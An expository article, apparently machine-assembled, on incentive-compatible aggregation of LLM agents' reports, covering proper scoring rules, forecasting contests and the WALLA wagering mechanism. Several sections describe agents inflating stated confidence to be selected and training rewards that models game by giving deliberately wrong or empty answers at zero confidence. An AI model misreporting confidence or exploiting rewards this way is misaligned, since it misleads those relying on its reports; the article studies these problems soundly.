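# Incentive-compatible aggregation of reports from multiple language model agents

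## What do the agents report, and why might they misreport?

Incentive-compatible aggregation means combining information from several parties under payment rules that make honesty each party's best strategy. The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants, and economists developed it for bidders, voters and human forecasters. Engineers now face the same problem when they combine answers or probabilities from several language models, or from several copies of one. Each model, together with its prompt, tools and memory, is an *agent*. An agent submits a *report*, and the *aggregator* is the rule or program that turns several reports into one answer, forecast or decision.

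Most aggregators take reports at face value. They count votes, average the reports, or give more weight to agents that state more confidence. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) warn in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that independent language model services could exaggerate their confidence to gain influence or reward. A company selling such a service has a clear motive to do this. The model's own motive is less clear, since it has no money of its own. Whether it has a reason to misreport depends partly on where the report goes, whether anyone can check it, and what it means to pay a model.

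### Ensembles, debates and pipelines

The simplest arrangement is an ensemble, whose members all work on the same question. Between January and April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots, most of them language models with a news search attached, forecast 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. To see how the bots did as a group, Metaculus pooled the forecasts of a team of them, taking the median on yes-or-no questions and averaging the distributions on numeric ones.

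In a debate, the agents argue and a judge decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 opposite statements about a little-known subject, one true and one false. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and then a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picked the statement that seemed right. One debate was about whether US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s restricted an existing market or whether the work was still exploratory research. The debater with the false statement defends it because it was told to, so its arguments are not evidence of what it believes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid this problem by having a "proposer" defend its own solution and leaving a "critic" free to agree or disagree.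 They also warn that many papers use "debate" for a round of discussion followed by a majority vote. That procedure has no judge, so it is really an ensemble whose members talk to each other.

In a pipeline, a coordinator chooses among agents. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives each of 100 websites its own agent, and a user's agent decides which of them to ask and then writes an answer from what they return. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this selection a competition: six agents each submit documents with a stated confidence that they are relevant, and the coordinator passes on the work of two. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) describes systems, including Google's Agent Development Kit, where the coordinator reads an "agent card" instead of a stated confidence. In this text, each agent lists its own capabilities,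 and it has an incentive to get itself chosen.

### What a report can be, and who can check it

Agents make four kinds of reports. An agent may give an answer, such as option B on a law exam, or a probability, such as 30% that OpenAI files in time. It may state a preference, such as a bid in an auction or a ranking of possible partners in the matching markets that *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) simulates. It may also judge another agent's work, as the critic does in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

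Unlike an answer or a forecast, which can in principle be checked against the world, a reported preference such as a bid describes what an item is worth to the agent or the user it acts for, and no later event will show that it was false. The incentives to misreport also vary with the type of report. An agent might overstate its confidence to be selected, falsify a ranking to get a better match, or judge a peer's work leniently where agents are rewarded for approving it.

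The designer also needs a way to verify reports. At Metaculus, it becomes known whether the company files, and the platform scores every forecast. When checking everything is too expensive, as it often is, the designer can audit at random. Zhou and colleagues check each candidate document with a fixed probability, 0.3 by default, set before the reports arrive. They divide the outcome-based part of the payment by that probability, so an agent's expected payment is the same as under full checking. Random audits do make payments less predictable. With six candidates and an audit rate of 0.1, more than half of all rounds have no audit (0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53), and when a document is audited, the outcome-based part of its payment is ten times its normal size.

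In the hardest case, the payer never learns the true answer. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses image labelling as an example. Several agents label the same picture, and the payer sees only their labels, so payments can depend only on how the labels compare with one another.

Han and colleagues also give a reason to reward honesty. They prove that reports are as useful as possible for every decision only if each agent examines the task and passes on what it saw without losing information. An agent can meet this condition while misreporting. If it always writes "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs, anyone who knows about the swap can undo it. But if it sometimes gives cats and dogs the same label, some information is lost permanently.

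### Payments, utility and what "best strategy" means

A *payment* is anything given or taken based on the reports, such as money, points or reward in training. A *mechanism* is an aggregation rule together with a payment rule. For example, suppose three agents forecast whether a bill will pass. The aggregator averages their probabilities, and after the vote each agent receives 1 − (r − y)² points, where r is the probability it stated and y is 1 if the bill passed and 0 if it failed. This is one version of the Brier score.

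An agent's *utility* is everything it stands to gain, which may include more than the payment. Zhou and colleagues write it as the agent's benefit from the aggregator's decision plus its transfer from the mechanism. If the most confident of the three forecasters also wins a contract worth 0.1 points, its utility is its score plus 0.1. The theory usually assumes that agents are risk-neutral, so only the expected value of this total matters.

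A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* when honest reporting is an agent's best strategy. For forecasts, Luo and colleagues put it like this. Let q be what agent i believes, p any other report it could make, p₋ᵢ the other agents' reports and πᵢ its payment. Then, with the outcome Y drawn according to q,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\big[\pi_i(q,\,p_{-i},\,Y)\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\big[\pi_i(p,\,p_{-i},\,Y)\big] \quad \text{for every } p \neq q.$$

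If an agent thinks the bill has a 70% chance of passing, it expects 0.79 points for reporting 0.7 and 0.75 points for reporting 0.9. Both expectations use the agent's own belief, so reporting 0.7 has the higher expected score whether or not 70% is a sensible estimate.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what it assumes about the other agents. In the example, their reports don't affect the score, so honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the others do. Economists also call such mechanisms strategy-proof. A sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid is another example, because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. But *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which shows that no reasonable rule for choosing among three or more options is strategy-proof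 for all possible preferences unless it lets one agent dictate the choice. Auctions can avoid this limit because they deal with a restricted kind of preference and can charge for the result.

A weaker guarantee is a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, where each agent's strategy maximizes its expected payoff as long as the others keep to theirs. Suppose two agents labelling images each earn a point when their labels match, and an agent that sees a dog thinks the other probably saw one too. Each agent then does best by labelling honestly if the other does, but if the other writes "cat" on every picture, it does best to write "cat" as well. Han and colleagues define truthfulness on the condition that everyone else is honest.

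A mechanism can also be *approximately* incentive-compatible, meaning that no agent can gain more than a small amount by lying. If the contract in the forecasting example is reduced to 0.01 points, the agent can gain at most 0.01 by lying. Overstating a probability by d lowers the expected score by d², so lying benefits the agent only if it shifts the report by less than 0.1. The user of the forecast has to decide whether a shift of nearly ten percentage points is small.

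Two more conditions concern payments rather than truthfulness. *Individual rationality* means that no agent expects to lose by taking part. If the entry fee is 0.9 points, a forecaster that gives the bill a 50% chance expects a score of 0.75 and will stay away. *Budget balance* means that payments sum to zero or, in the weak form, that the mechanism never pays out more than it takes in. If the three agents score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and each receives its own score minus the average, the payments are +0.2, 0 and −0.2, so the organiser owes nothing overall. The plain Brier scheme is not budget-balanced, because somebody has to fund every point.

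### How a payment reaches a model

All these definitions assume that the agent tries to maximize its payment. A payment can reach a language model by three routes, and "best strategy" means something different for each.

Payments can influence an agent through training, where they serve as rewards and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Luo and colleagues use a version of this method, with payouts training a network that reads a model's internal states and decides how much to stake on its forecast. The best strategy in this setting is whatever pattern of reports collects the most reward over the course of training, and nobody has to choose it. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that trained agents will not come to value reward above all else. According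 to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees and holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward.

Whether a model cares about reward matters to an aggregator mostly after training ends. During training, either view predicts a push towards the reports that earn the most reward. Afterwards, a model that cares about reward would presumably lie wherever it expected lying to be rewarded, while one that had only learned a habit of honesty might keep it, or might lose it in situations unlike those it trained on. Noise in training could also easily hide the penalty for a small misreport, since under the Brier score a misreport of five percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.0025 points. And if the reward comes from a fallible judge, the most rewarded report may be a wrong answer that the judge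 accepts. Elasky and colleagues point out that judges who approve faulty solutions teach a model that flawed reasoning is good enough.

The designer can also leave the weights alone and tell the model in the prompt what it will earn. The best strategy is then the report that scores highest under the stated rule, but to find it the model has to adopt that objective, understand the rule and do the calculation. Promising a reward seems to do little by itself. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) offered five models from 2024 and early 2025 tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars for right answers to hard science and engineering questions. With 25 trials per question, they found no meaningful overall change in accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues told agents that confidence would decide who got selected, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on average. The two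 results probably don't conflict, because a payoff rule can change the confidence a model states even though a tip can't add to its knowledge. However, another prompt can undo an incentive set this way. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) builds an impossibility argument on this, because the classical theory of VCG payments (which charge each agent for the loss it causes the others) assumes that every agent has one fixed set of values.

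The last route is to pay whoever runs the model. In the Metaculus tournament, the people who built the bots received a prize pool of $50,000, and according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* page, developers compete for $175,000 a year. Here a person looks for the best strategy by deciding which model to use, how to prompt it and what to do with its output. Suppose a developer notices that her model is overconfident and has her code move every forecast a little towards 50%. The submitted number differs from the one the model produced, but nobody has lied, because the agent is the whole system and the submitted number is its best estimate. Incentives matter to people like her, and Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores partly to get developers to forecast on more questions.

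This route fits the economic theory best of the three, but developers also want publicity, customers and investors, which the mechanism doesn't control. Zhou and colleagues exclude such outside benefits from their guarantee for that reason.

### Misreporting, error and miscalibration

An agent can make a false report without being dishonest. Let q be the agent's belief and r its report. In strategic misreporting, the agent makes r differ from q because it benefits from doing so. In an honest error, r equals q but q favors the wrong answer, as when an agent sincerely picks the wrong article of a statute. Miscalibration is a pattern over many reports, as when an agent sincerely reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. Han and colleagues add laziness, where an agent guesses instead of looking for the answer.

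Honest error and strategic misreporting can look identical. A string of 90% forecasts that come true 70% of the time might come from a sincere but overconfident agent or from a well-calibrated one that exaggerates in order to be selected. Changing the payoff while holding everything else fixed separates the two. Zhou and colleagues froze each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence, then asked again under different payoff rules, including a neutral request with no payoff. Even under the neutral request, the second answer differed from the first by 0.185 on average. The shift of 0.218 that they attribute to incentives is measured from that neutral answer, so ordinary variation between answers does not account for it.

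This instability makes it unclear what q represents in a language model. Belief is at least a familiar idea when the forecaster is human. For a language model, Zhou and colleagues use the confidence it stated before it was told about payoffs, and they acknowledge that this is a proxy for something nobody can observe. A theorem about "true beliefs" therefore applies to a model only to the extent that some proxy behaves like a true belief.

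Better calibration does not remove the incentive problem either. In the same work, a procedure that let agents revise their confidence together cut their Brier loss from 0.414 to 0.198. The researchers then had a program choose the report that maximized each agent's reward under a rule that used a Brier score but still let agents benefit from being selected. These reports differed from the improved beliefs by 0.221 on average. No language model chose them, so the figure describes the rule's incentives rather than the behaviour of models.

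### Two honest agents, one false belief

Even perfect incentives don't correct a mistaken belief. Suppose two agents assess a false statement, and both are 90% confident that it is true, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken web pages. Under the Brier score (here, one minus the squared error), each expects to score 0.91 by reporting 0.9 and only 0.27 by reporting 0.1. Each therefore reports 0.9 and scores 0.19, when reporting 0.1 would have scored 0.99. Multiplying the rewards by a thousand doesn't change which report the agents expect to score higher. Reweighting the agents doesn't help either, because every weighted average of 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.9. A mechanism that rewards the agents for agreeing with each other would give both full marks.

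Language models share false beliefs often enough to matter in practice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in rough numerical estimates from fifteen models. Any two models' average errors on each item correlated at 0.827, or at 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme items. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this correlation, though removing the suspect items changed little.

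Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that models that missed a test question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 0.843, against 0.905 for the best single model. They conclude that voting does not help, which is a bit harsh, since the vote still beat eleven of the fifteen. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, from which they infer that the group "knows" the answer but the vote fails to extract it. This seems too generous, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

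Lack of skill does similar damage. When Metaculus pooled its bots, teams of two to ten scored somewhat better than the top bot alone, but adding more and weaker bots made the group forecast clearly worse. Nothing suggests that the weaker bots deliberately distorted their forecasts.

Payments can still help with ignorance indirectly. They can make it worthwhile for an agent or its developer to run another search before answering, and Han and colleagues design their payments to cover the cost of searching. They can also shift influence towards agents that expect to do better than the rest, as the stakes in Luo and colleagues' mechanism are meant to do. These remedies only work if there is evidence someone could find or an agent that already knows better than the others.

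## Can agents be paid for honest forecasts when the outcome becomes known?

A designer can make honesty the best strategy for an agent that forecasts alone and cares only about its score. The designer scores the agent's probability forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, a method meteorologists developed in the 1950s, which gives the agent its highest expected score when it reports its true belief. The problem gets harder when several agents compete for one prize, or when the aggregator also wants to know how much weight each forecast deserves.

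### Why the Brier score rewards the true belief

Suppose an agent believes that a bill will pass with probability q, and reports r. Under the Brier score it loses (1 − r)² points if the bill passes and r² points if it fails, so it expects to lose

$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The agent can't change q(1 − q), which comes from its own uncertainty. It controls only (r − q)², the square of its misreport, which is zero when r = q. Adding a constant to the score or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the best report, according to *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018), so the designer can choose the size of the payments.

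The logarithmic score gives an agent that reports probability r a score of ln r if the bill passes and ln(1 − r) if it fails. If the agent believes the bill will pass with probability q, its expected score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). The slope, q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = q, so reporting the true belief again maximizes the expected score. However, the penalty for an error is much larger near 0% or 100%. Under the Brier score, reporting one percentage point below the true belief reduces the expected score by 0.0001 whether that belief is 50% or 2%. Under the logarithmic score, the reduction is 0.0002 at 50% and 0.0039 at 2%, about twenty times as much. An agent that reports 0% for something that then happens receives a score of negative infinity.

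That severity may appeal to someone who worries about rare disasters, but several of the mechanisms below require bounded scores, so they can't use the logarithmic score.

### Training models on proper scores

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model trained this way loses nothing by guessing, and nothing by sounding sure of its guesses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence r along with its answer and changed the reward to

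$$R = y-(r-y)^2,$$

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model says so, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which is p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and then stating the real chance that it is right.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the model can get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues used only the Brier term to train a model they had already trained for accuracy, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

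Using the logarithmic score instead creates a similar loophole, even if right answers are still rewarded. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns zero. In a toy task, models guessed the next draw from a five-way lottery after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model trained on the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right, while the Brier-trained model got 34.4% right. But on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several paragraphs, the model trained on the logarithmic score behaved normally and reached 59.5% accuracy. The toy task's prompt explicitly allowed the invalid answer, which must have made the loophole easier to find.

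Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards have this flaw. Adding a Brier term to the reward for right answers is safe only if its weight is no more than 1. At a weight of 2, the honest expected reward is 2p² − p, where p is the model's chance of being right, and sabotage gives a higher expected reward whenever p is below 50%. They found that models sometimes exploit such rewards on practical datasets by giving up on some questions. A developer who increases the Brier term's weight to improve calibration could therefore end up with fewer right answers.

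In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

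| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier stating the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

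The drop from 0.37 to 0.03 slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the model in the second row never had to state a confidence during training. The classifier is a tougher comparison and comes fairly close, though it requires a second model. On mathematics, the method and the classifier tied at 0.10. Calibration error remained high on unfamiliar datasets, at 0.21, where the model often gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

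Still, the stated confidences were good enough to help an aggregator. A confidence-weighted vote over several sampled answers to each question beat a plain majority vote.

If the designer knows the right label for every training example, they can optimize the scoring rule directly instead of using reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that this leads to the same optimum without the noise from sampling answers.

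Forecasts of real events are harder to train on, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was a good forecast. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 synthetic ones, with news headlines from before each forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of the model's forecasts gave an average Brier loss of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which is probably a much larger model. Its calibration error was 0.062, compared with 0.093 for o1. Polymarket's prices were clearly better, with a Brier loss of 0.151.

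They also found that a routine step in the training algorithm can undo the scoring rule's incentive for honesty. The standard version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several forecasts for each question, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model samples two forecasts, 0% and 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the 0% forecast scores better by 0.01, and if it does happen, it scores worse by 0.19. The honest 10% forecast therefore scores better on average. But the division makes both gaps the same size, so training favors the 0% forecast because it scores better nine times out of ten.

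With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% did, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese halfway through an answer. Damani and colleagues also dropped the division.

All these experiments measure calibration, which differs from honesty. The reward compares a report with an outcome, so training can change the model's "beliefs", its reports, or both, and better calibration doesn't show which changed. Training could even worsen the reasoning behind a forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach models to rationalize whatever happened.

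### Paying only the best forecaster

Contests distort forecasts in the same way as the division in GRPO, because they reward being ahead regardless of the margin. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and another believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly and the better score wins the prize, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it considers 20% likely. If it instead reports more than 90%, it wins whenever the event happens, which it considers 80% likely.

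People in forecasting contests sometimes choose their entries to win a prize rather than to report their beliefs. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Some exaggeration may even be useful. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. They reply that better aggregation methods consistently outperform simple averaging and can take advantage of honest reports. One such method pushes the average towards the extremes, which at least lets the aggregator control the amount of exaggeration.

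They prove that no deterministic contest can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some false reports must do exactly as well as the true one. Their repair is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters and scores s between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

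$$f_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\Big(s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_j\Big).$$

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with the gap between its score and the average of the others' scores. Forecaster i can't affect the others' scores, so it maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its own expected score. In the example, the forecaster that believes 80% estimates its chance of winning at 50.5% if it reports honestly and 49.4% if it reports 95%. Its attitude to risk doesn't matter because there is only one prize, so its best strategy is always to maximize its chance of winning.

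The drawback is that luck largely determines who wins. No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of forecasters, so in a contest the size of the Metaculus tournament, with 173 bots, even a perfect forecaster would win at most 1.2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest can do better for two forecasters and a single event.

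With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. But this method guarantees honesty only if forecasters treat the events as independent, and ten questions about the same election would not meet that condition.

The organiser also has to decide what "best" means, because proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasts differently. If an event has a 70% chance, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 51% above one of 90%, while the spherical score ranks the 90% forecast higher. The organiser cannot use the logarithmic score because it is unbounded, and Witkowski and colleagues prove that no smooth, truthful contest that treats all forecasters alike can reliably favour whoever does better on an unbounded score.

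### Betting for influence

An aggregator that averages forecasts has to decide how much each one should count. Agents can easily exaggerate their confidence, but they may be more careful if they have to stake something on it. In a wagering mechanism, each agent submits a forecast and a wager, and the aggregator can use the wagers as weights. The standard design is the weighted-score wagering mechanism. If agent i wagers wᵢ and scores sᵢ, it receives

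$$\pi_i=w_i\left(s_i-\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}\right).$$

An agent gains if it scores above the weighted average and loses if it scores below, and the payments sum to zero. According to *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016), Lambert and colleagues showed in 2008 that only mechanisms of this type satisfy a set of desirable conditions, including truthfulness and budget balance.

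Luo and colleagues identify two faults that matter for agents that learn. Both are easier to see after rearranging the formula. Let W be the total wagered by the other agents and b their weighted average score. Then

$$\pi_i=\frac{w_i\,W}{w_i+W}\,(s_i-b).$$

The fraction grows with wᵢ. An agent that expects to beat the others should therefore bet as much as the rules allow, and one that expects to do worse should bet nothing. An agent with a slight edge should bet the same amount as one with a large edge, so the wagers make poor weights.

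The other fault is that the usual proof of truthfulness assumes an agent wouldn't change its mind after seeing the other reports. Without that assumption, the others' wagers can carry information about the outcome. Suppose an agent wagers 1 and thinks an event has a 50% chance, but knows that the others are well informed and will wager 3 in total if the event is going to happen and 1 if it isn't. The others' fraction of the total wagered is then 3/4 when the event happens and 1/2 when it doesn't. The agent's score counts for more when the event happens, so its best report is 60%.

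### How WALLA changes the payout

Luo and colleagues call their alternative WALLA, short for advantage-aligned wagering mechanisms for LLM aggregation. It pays

$$\pi_i=w_i\,(s_i-b_{-i}-c\,w_i),$$

where c is a positive constant set by the designer. The baseline b₋ᵢ is computed from the other agents' forecasts and wagers only, which is why they call it a leave-one-out baseline. The last term charges the agent for betting, and the charge grows with the square of the wager.

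For any fixed positive wager, honesty is a dominant strategy. The agent's forecast doesn't appear in b₋ᵢ or in the charge, so the forecast can affect the agent's payout only through sᵢ. Because the scoring rule is proper, the expected value of sᵢ is highest when the agent reports its belief, whatever the other agents do. If the others' reports are informative, they may change what the agent believes, but reporting the updated belief is still best. An agent that wagers nothing has no reason to be honest, but its forecast also has no weight.

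Let A be the agent's expected advantage, meaning its expected score minus the expected baseline. The expected payout is wA − cw², which is highest at w = A/(2c). If A is zero or negative, the agent should wager nothing. With A = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the best wager is 0.2, and the expected payout is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. Wagering 0.1 would yield 0.015 on average, and wagering 0.4 would yield zero. An agent can still overbet to gain influence, but this lowers its expected payout. The guarantee covers only these payouts, so an agent that profits from influence in other ways may still gain by overbetting.

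An agent bets according to the advantage it believes it has. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of an event that has a 50% chance of happening, while the others report 50%. It expects an advantage of 0.16 and bets 0.16, so the worst forecast gets the largest weight if the others see no advantage for themselves. The agent loses 0.038 points on average each time, which may teach it to bet less on later questions, but that doesn't help with the first one. If all agents hold the same belief, nobody has an advantage, everyone's best wager is zero, and the aggregator has no weights. Luo and colleagues expect model updates and changing questions to keep agents betting in practice.

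### Two baselines, and a profit without information

WALLA has two versions. WALLA I averages the other agents' scores, weighted by their wagers, while WALLA II averages their forecasts and then scores the average.

The difference matters when the others disagree. Suppose two agents bet equal amounts on forecasts of 20% and 80%. Under the Brier score, one will get 0.96 and the other 0.36, an average of 0.66. A third agent that reports 50% is certain to get 0.75. In WALLA I, with c = 0.5, it can wager 0.09 and gain about 0.004 points whatever the outcome. This *arbitrage* requires the agent to know or guess the other forecasts, but not to know anything about the question. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) describes the same arbitrage in the weighted-score mechanism. It doesn't contradict the truthfulness theorem, because an agent with a belief of its own would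 still expect to earn more by reporting it.

WALLA II removes this opportunity. The average of the other forecasts is 50%, which also scores 0.75, so copying it gains nothing.

In exchange, WALLA II gives up *normality*, the condition that an agent shouldn't benefit when a competitor's forecast moves closer to what the agent believes. Suppose agent 1 believes 50%, agent 2 reports 100% with a wager of 1, and agent 3 reports 0% with a wager of 2. The others' wager-weighted average is 33%. If agent 2 switches to 50%, which agent 1 considers exactly right, the average falls to 17%. This makes the baseline worse and raises agent 1's expected advantage from 0.028 to 0.111, because agent 2's extreme forecast had been cancelling out part of agent 3's error. The choice between WALLA I and WALLA II is therefore between allowing riskless profits and allowing an agent to gain from a rival's improvement.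 Riskless profits look like the bigger problem if strangers can join.

Neither version balances its budget exactly, because leaving each agent out of its own baseline stops gains and losses from cancelling. But if scores lie between 0 and 1, the charge on wagers limits the organiser's loss to 1/(4c) points per question, or half a point at c = 0.5, however many agents take part. Doubling c halves both this limit and the best wager for any given advantage.

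### What the WALLA experiments tested

The experiments show how well learned wagers work as weights, but they don't test whether language models report honestly. Luo and colleagues read each forecast directly from the probabilities that a model assigned to its possible answers, so the models had no opportunity to misreport. They kept the models fixed and trained only the small networks that choose the wagers. The only support for truthfulness is therefore the proof.

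The four models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. Four of the five datasets consist of existing questions: PubMedQA (yes-or-no questions about medical research), MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams), MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science, used only for testing after training on MMLU). The fifth, BayesX, is a synthetic forecasting task.

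The comparison included seven other methods. Three need no training: equal weights, weights based on each model's confidence (SelfCertainty), and weights based on how predictable each model finds the question's text (PackLLM). Three are routers, which are trained centrally to learn which model suits each question. The seventh and strongest, stacked generalization, trains one network on the internal states of all the models, which separate companies would be unlikely to share.

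The table gives accuracy in percent, with calibration error in percentage points in brackets. The PubMedQA column uses four copies of Aloe. For each question, only one copy, picked at random, was given the relevant research abstract. The other columns use the four different models.

| Method | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 71.7 (2.3) | 76.5 (8.1) | 85.2 (5.1) | 87.4 (7.4) |
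| SelfCertainty | 79.2 (2.7) | 74.4 (4.6) | 86.6 (1.4) | 89.2 (2.7) |
| PackLLM | 85.2 (10.2) | 79.0 (9.9) | 84.9 (5.1) | 86.3 (6.9) |
| Stacked generalization | 87.8 (7.5) | 82.7 (2.2) | 87.1 (2.0) | 90.4 (2.2) |
| WALLA I | 87.0 (9.8) | 81.2 (7.6) | 86.8 (3.3) | 89.9 (6.2) |

WALLA I came within about 1.5 points of stacked generalization on every benchmark, without the agents sharing internal states. WALLA II gave similar results. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, Gemma alone scored 87.2% and 90.4%, so the group did not improve on its best member. Calibration was also mediocre. Replacing the ordinary weighted average with a geometric one cut the calibration error on MedMCQA from 7.6 to 2.1 but lowered accuracy by about one point.

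When four different models answered PubMedQA questions and one of them received the relevant abstract, WALLA I scored 82.1%, compared with 84.8% for stacked generalization and 83.6% for PackLLM. Giving a second model an irrelevant abstract lowered PackLLM to 77.0% but WALLA I only to 81.2%. The wager networks had apparently learned to distinguish useful abstracts from irrelevant ones, not just to detect whether an abstract was present.

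BayesX provides the clearest evidence for using wagers rather than stated confidence. Each question starts with a prior probability of 10% or 90%, and one copy of Gemma sees evidence that moves the right answer towards 50%, so the informed copy looks the least confident. SelfCertainty always gave it the lowest weight, and WALLA always gave it the highest. With four copies, WALLA I's forecasts were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for equal weights and 44 for SelfCertainty. But with twelve copies, WALLA I's error grew to 24 points, while stacked generalization's stayed at 8. The informed copy still had the highest weight, so the small bets of the eleven uninformed copies had probably added up.

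On ordinary questions, confidence was better than WALLA I at identifying the best forecaster. Luo and colleagues measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 for each question where the model with the best Brier score has the largest weight, one half where it has the second largest, and so on. On MMLU, SelfCertainty scored 0.89 and WALLA I 0.83. Part of the reason is that when every model is right, the most confident one automatically has the best Brier score. Without the questions that all four models got right, the scores were closer, at 0.78 and 0.76. SelfCertainty also benefited because none of these models had any reason to exaggerate its confidence.

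The payouts show a weakness in how the networks learned to bet. An agent can always wager nothing, so in theory none should expect to lose. On MMLU, however, all four models lost points on average, although the losses for Gemma and Llama were within the margin of error. On MedMCQA, Gemma lost 0.9 points per hundred questions. Correcting its overconfidence cut this loss to 0.45 points, so the mechanism rewards a developer for calibrating a model.

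Overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers trained each network to predict the wager that would have been best in hindsight, which can never be negative. Suppose a model beats the baseline by 0.4 on half of its questions and trails by 0.4 on the other half, with no way to tell which is which. It has no advantage on average, so it should bet nothing. But with c = 0.5, the best wagers in hindsight are 0.4 and 0, so the network learns to bet their average, 0.2, and loses an average of 0.02 points per question.

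## Can VCG payments make agents report truthfully?

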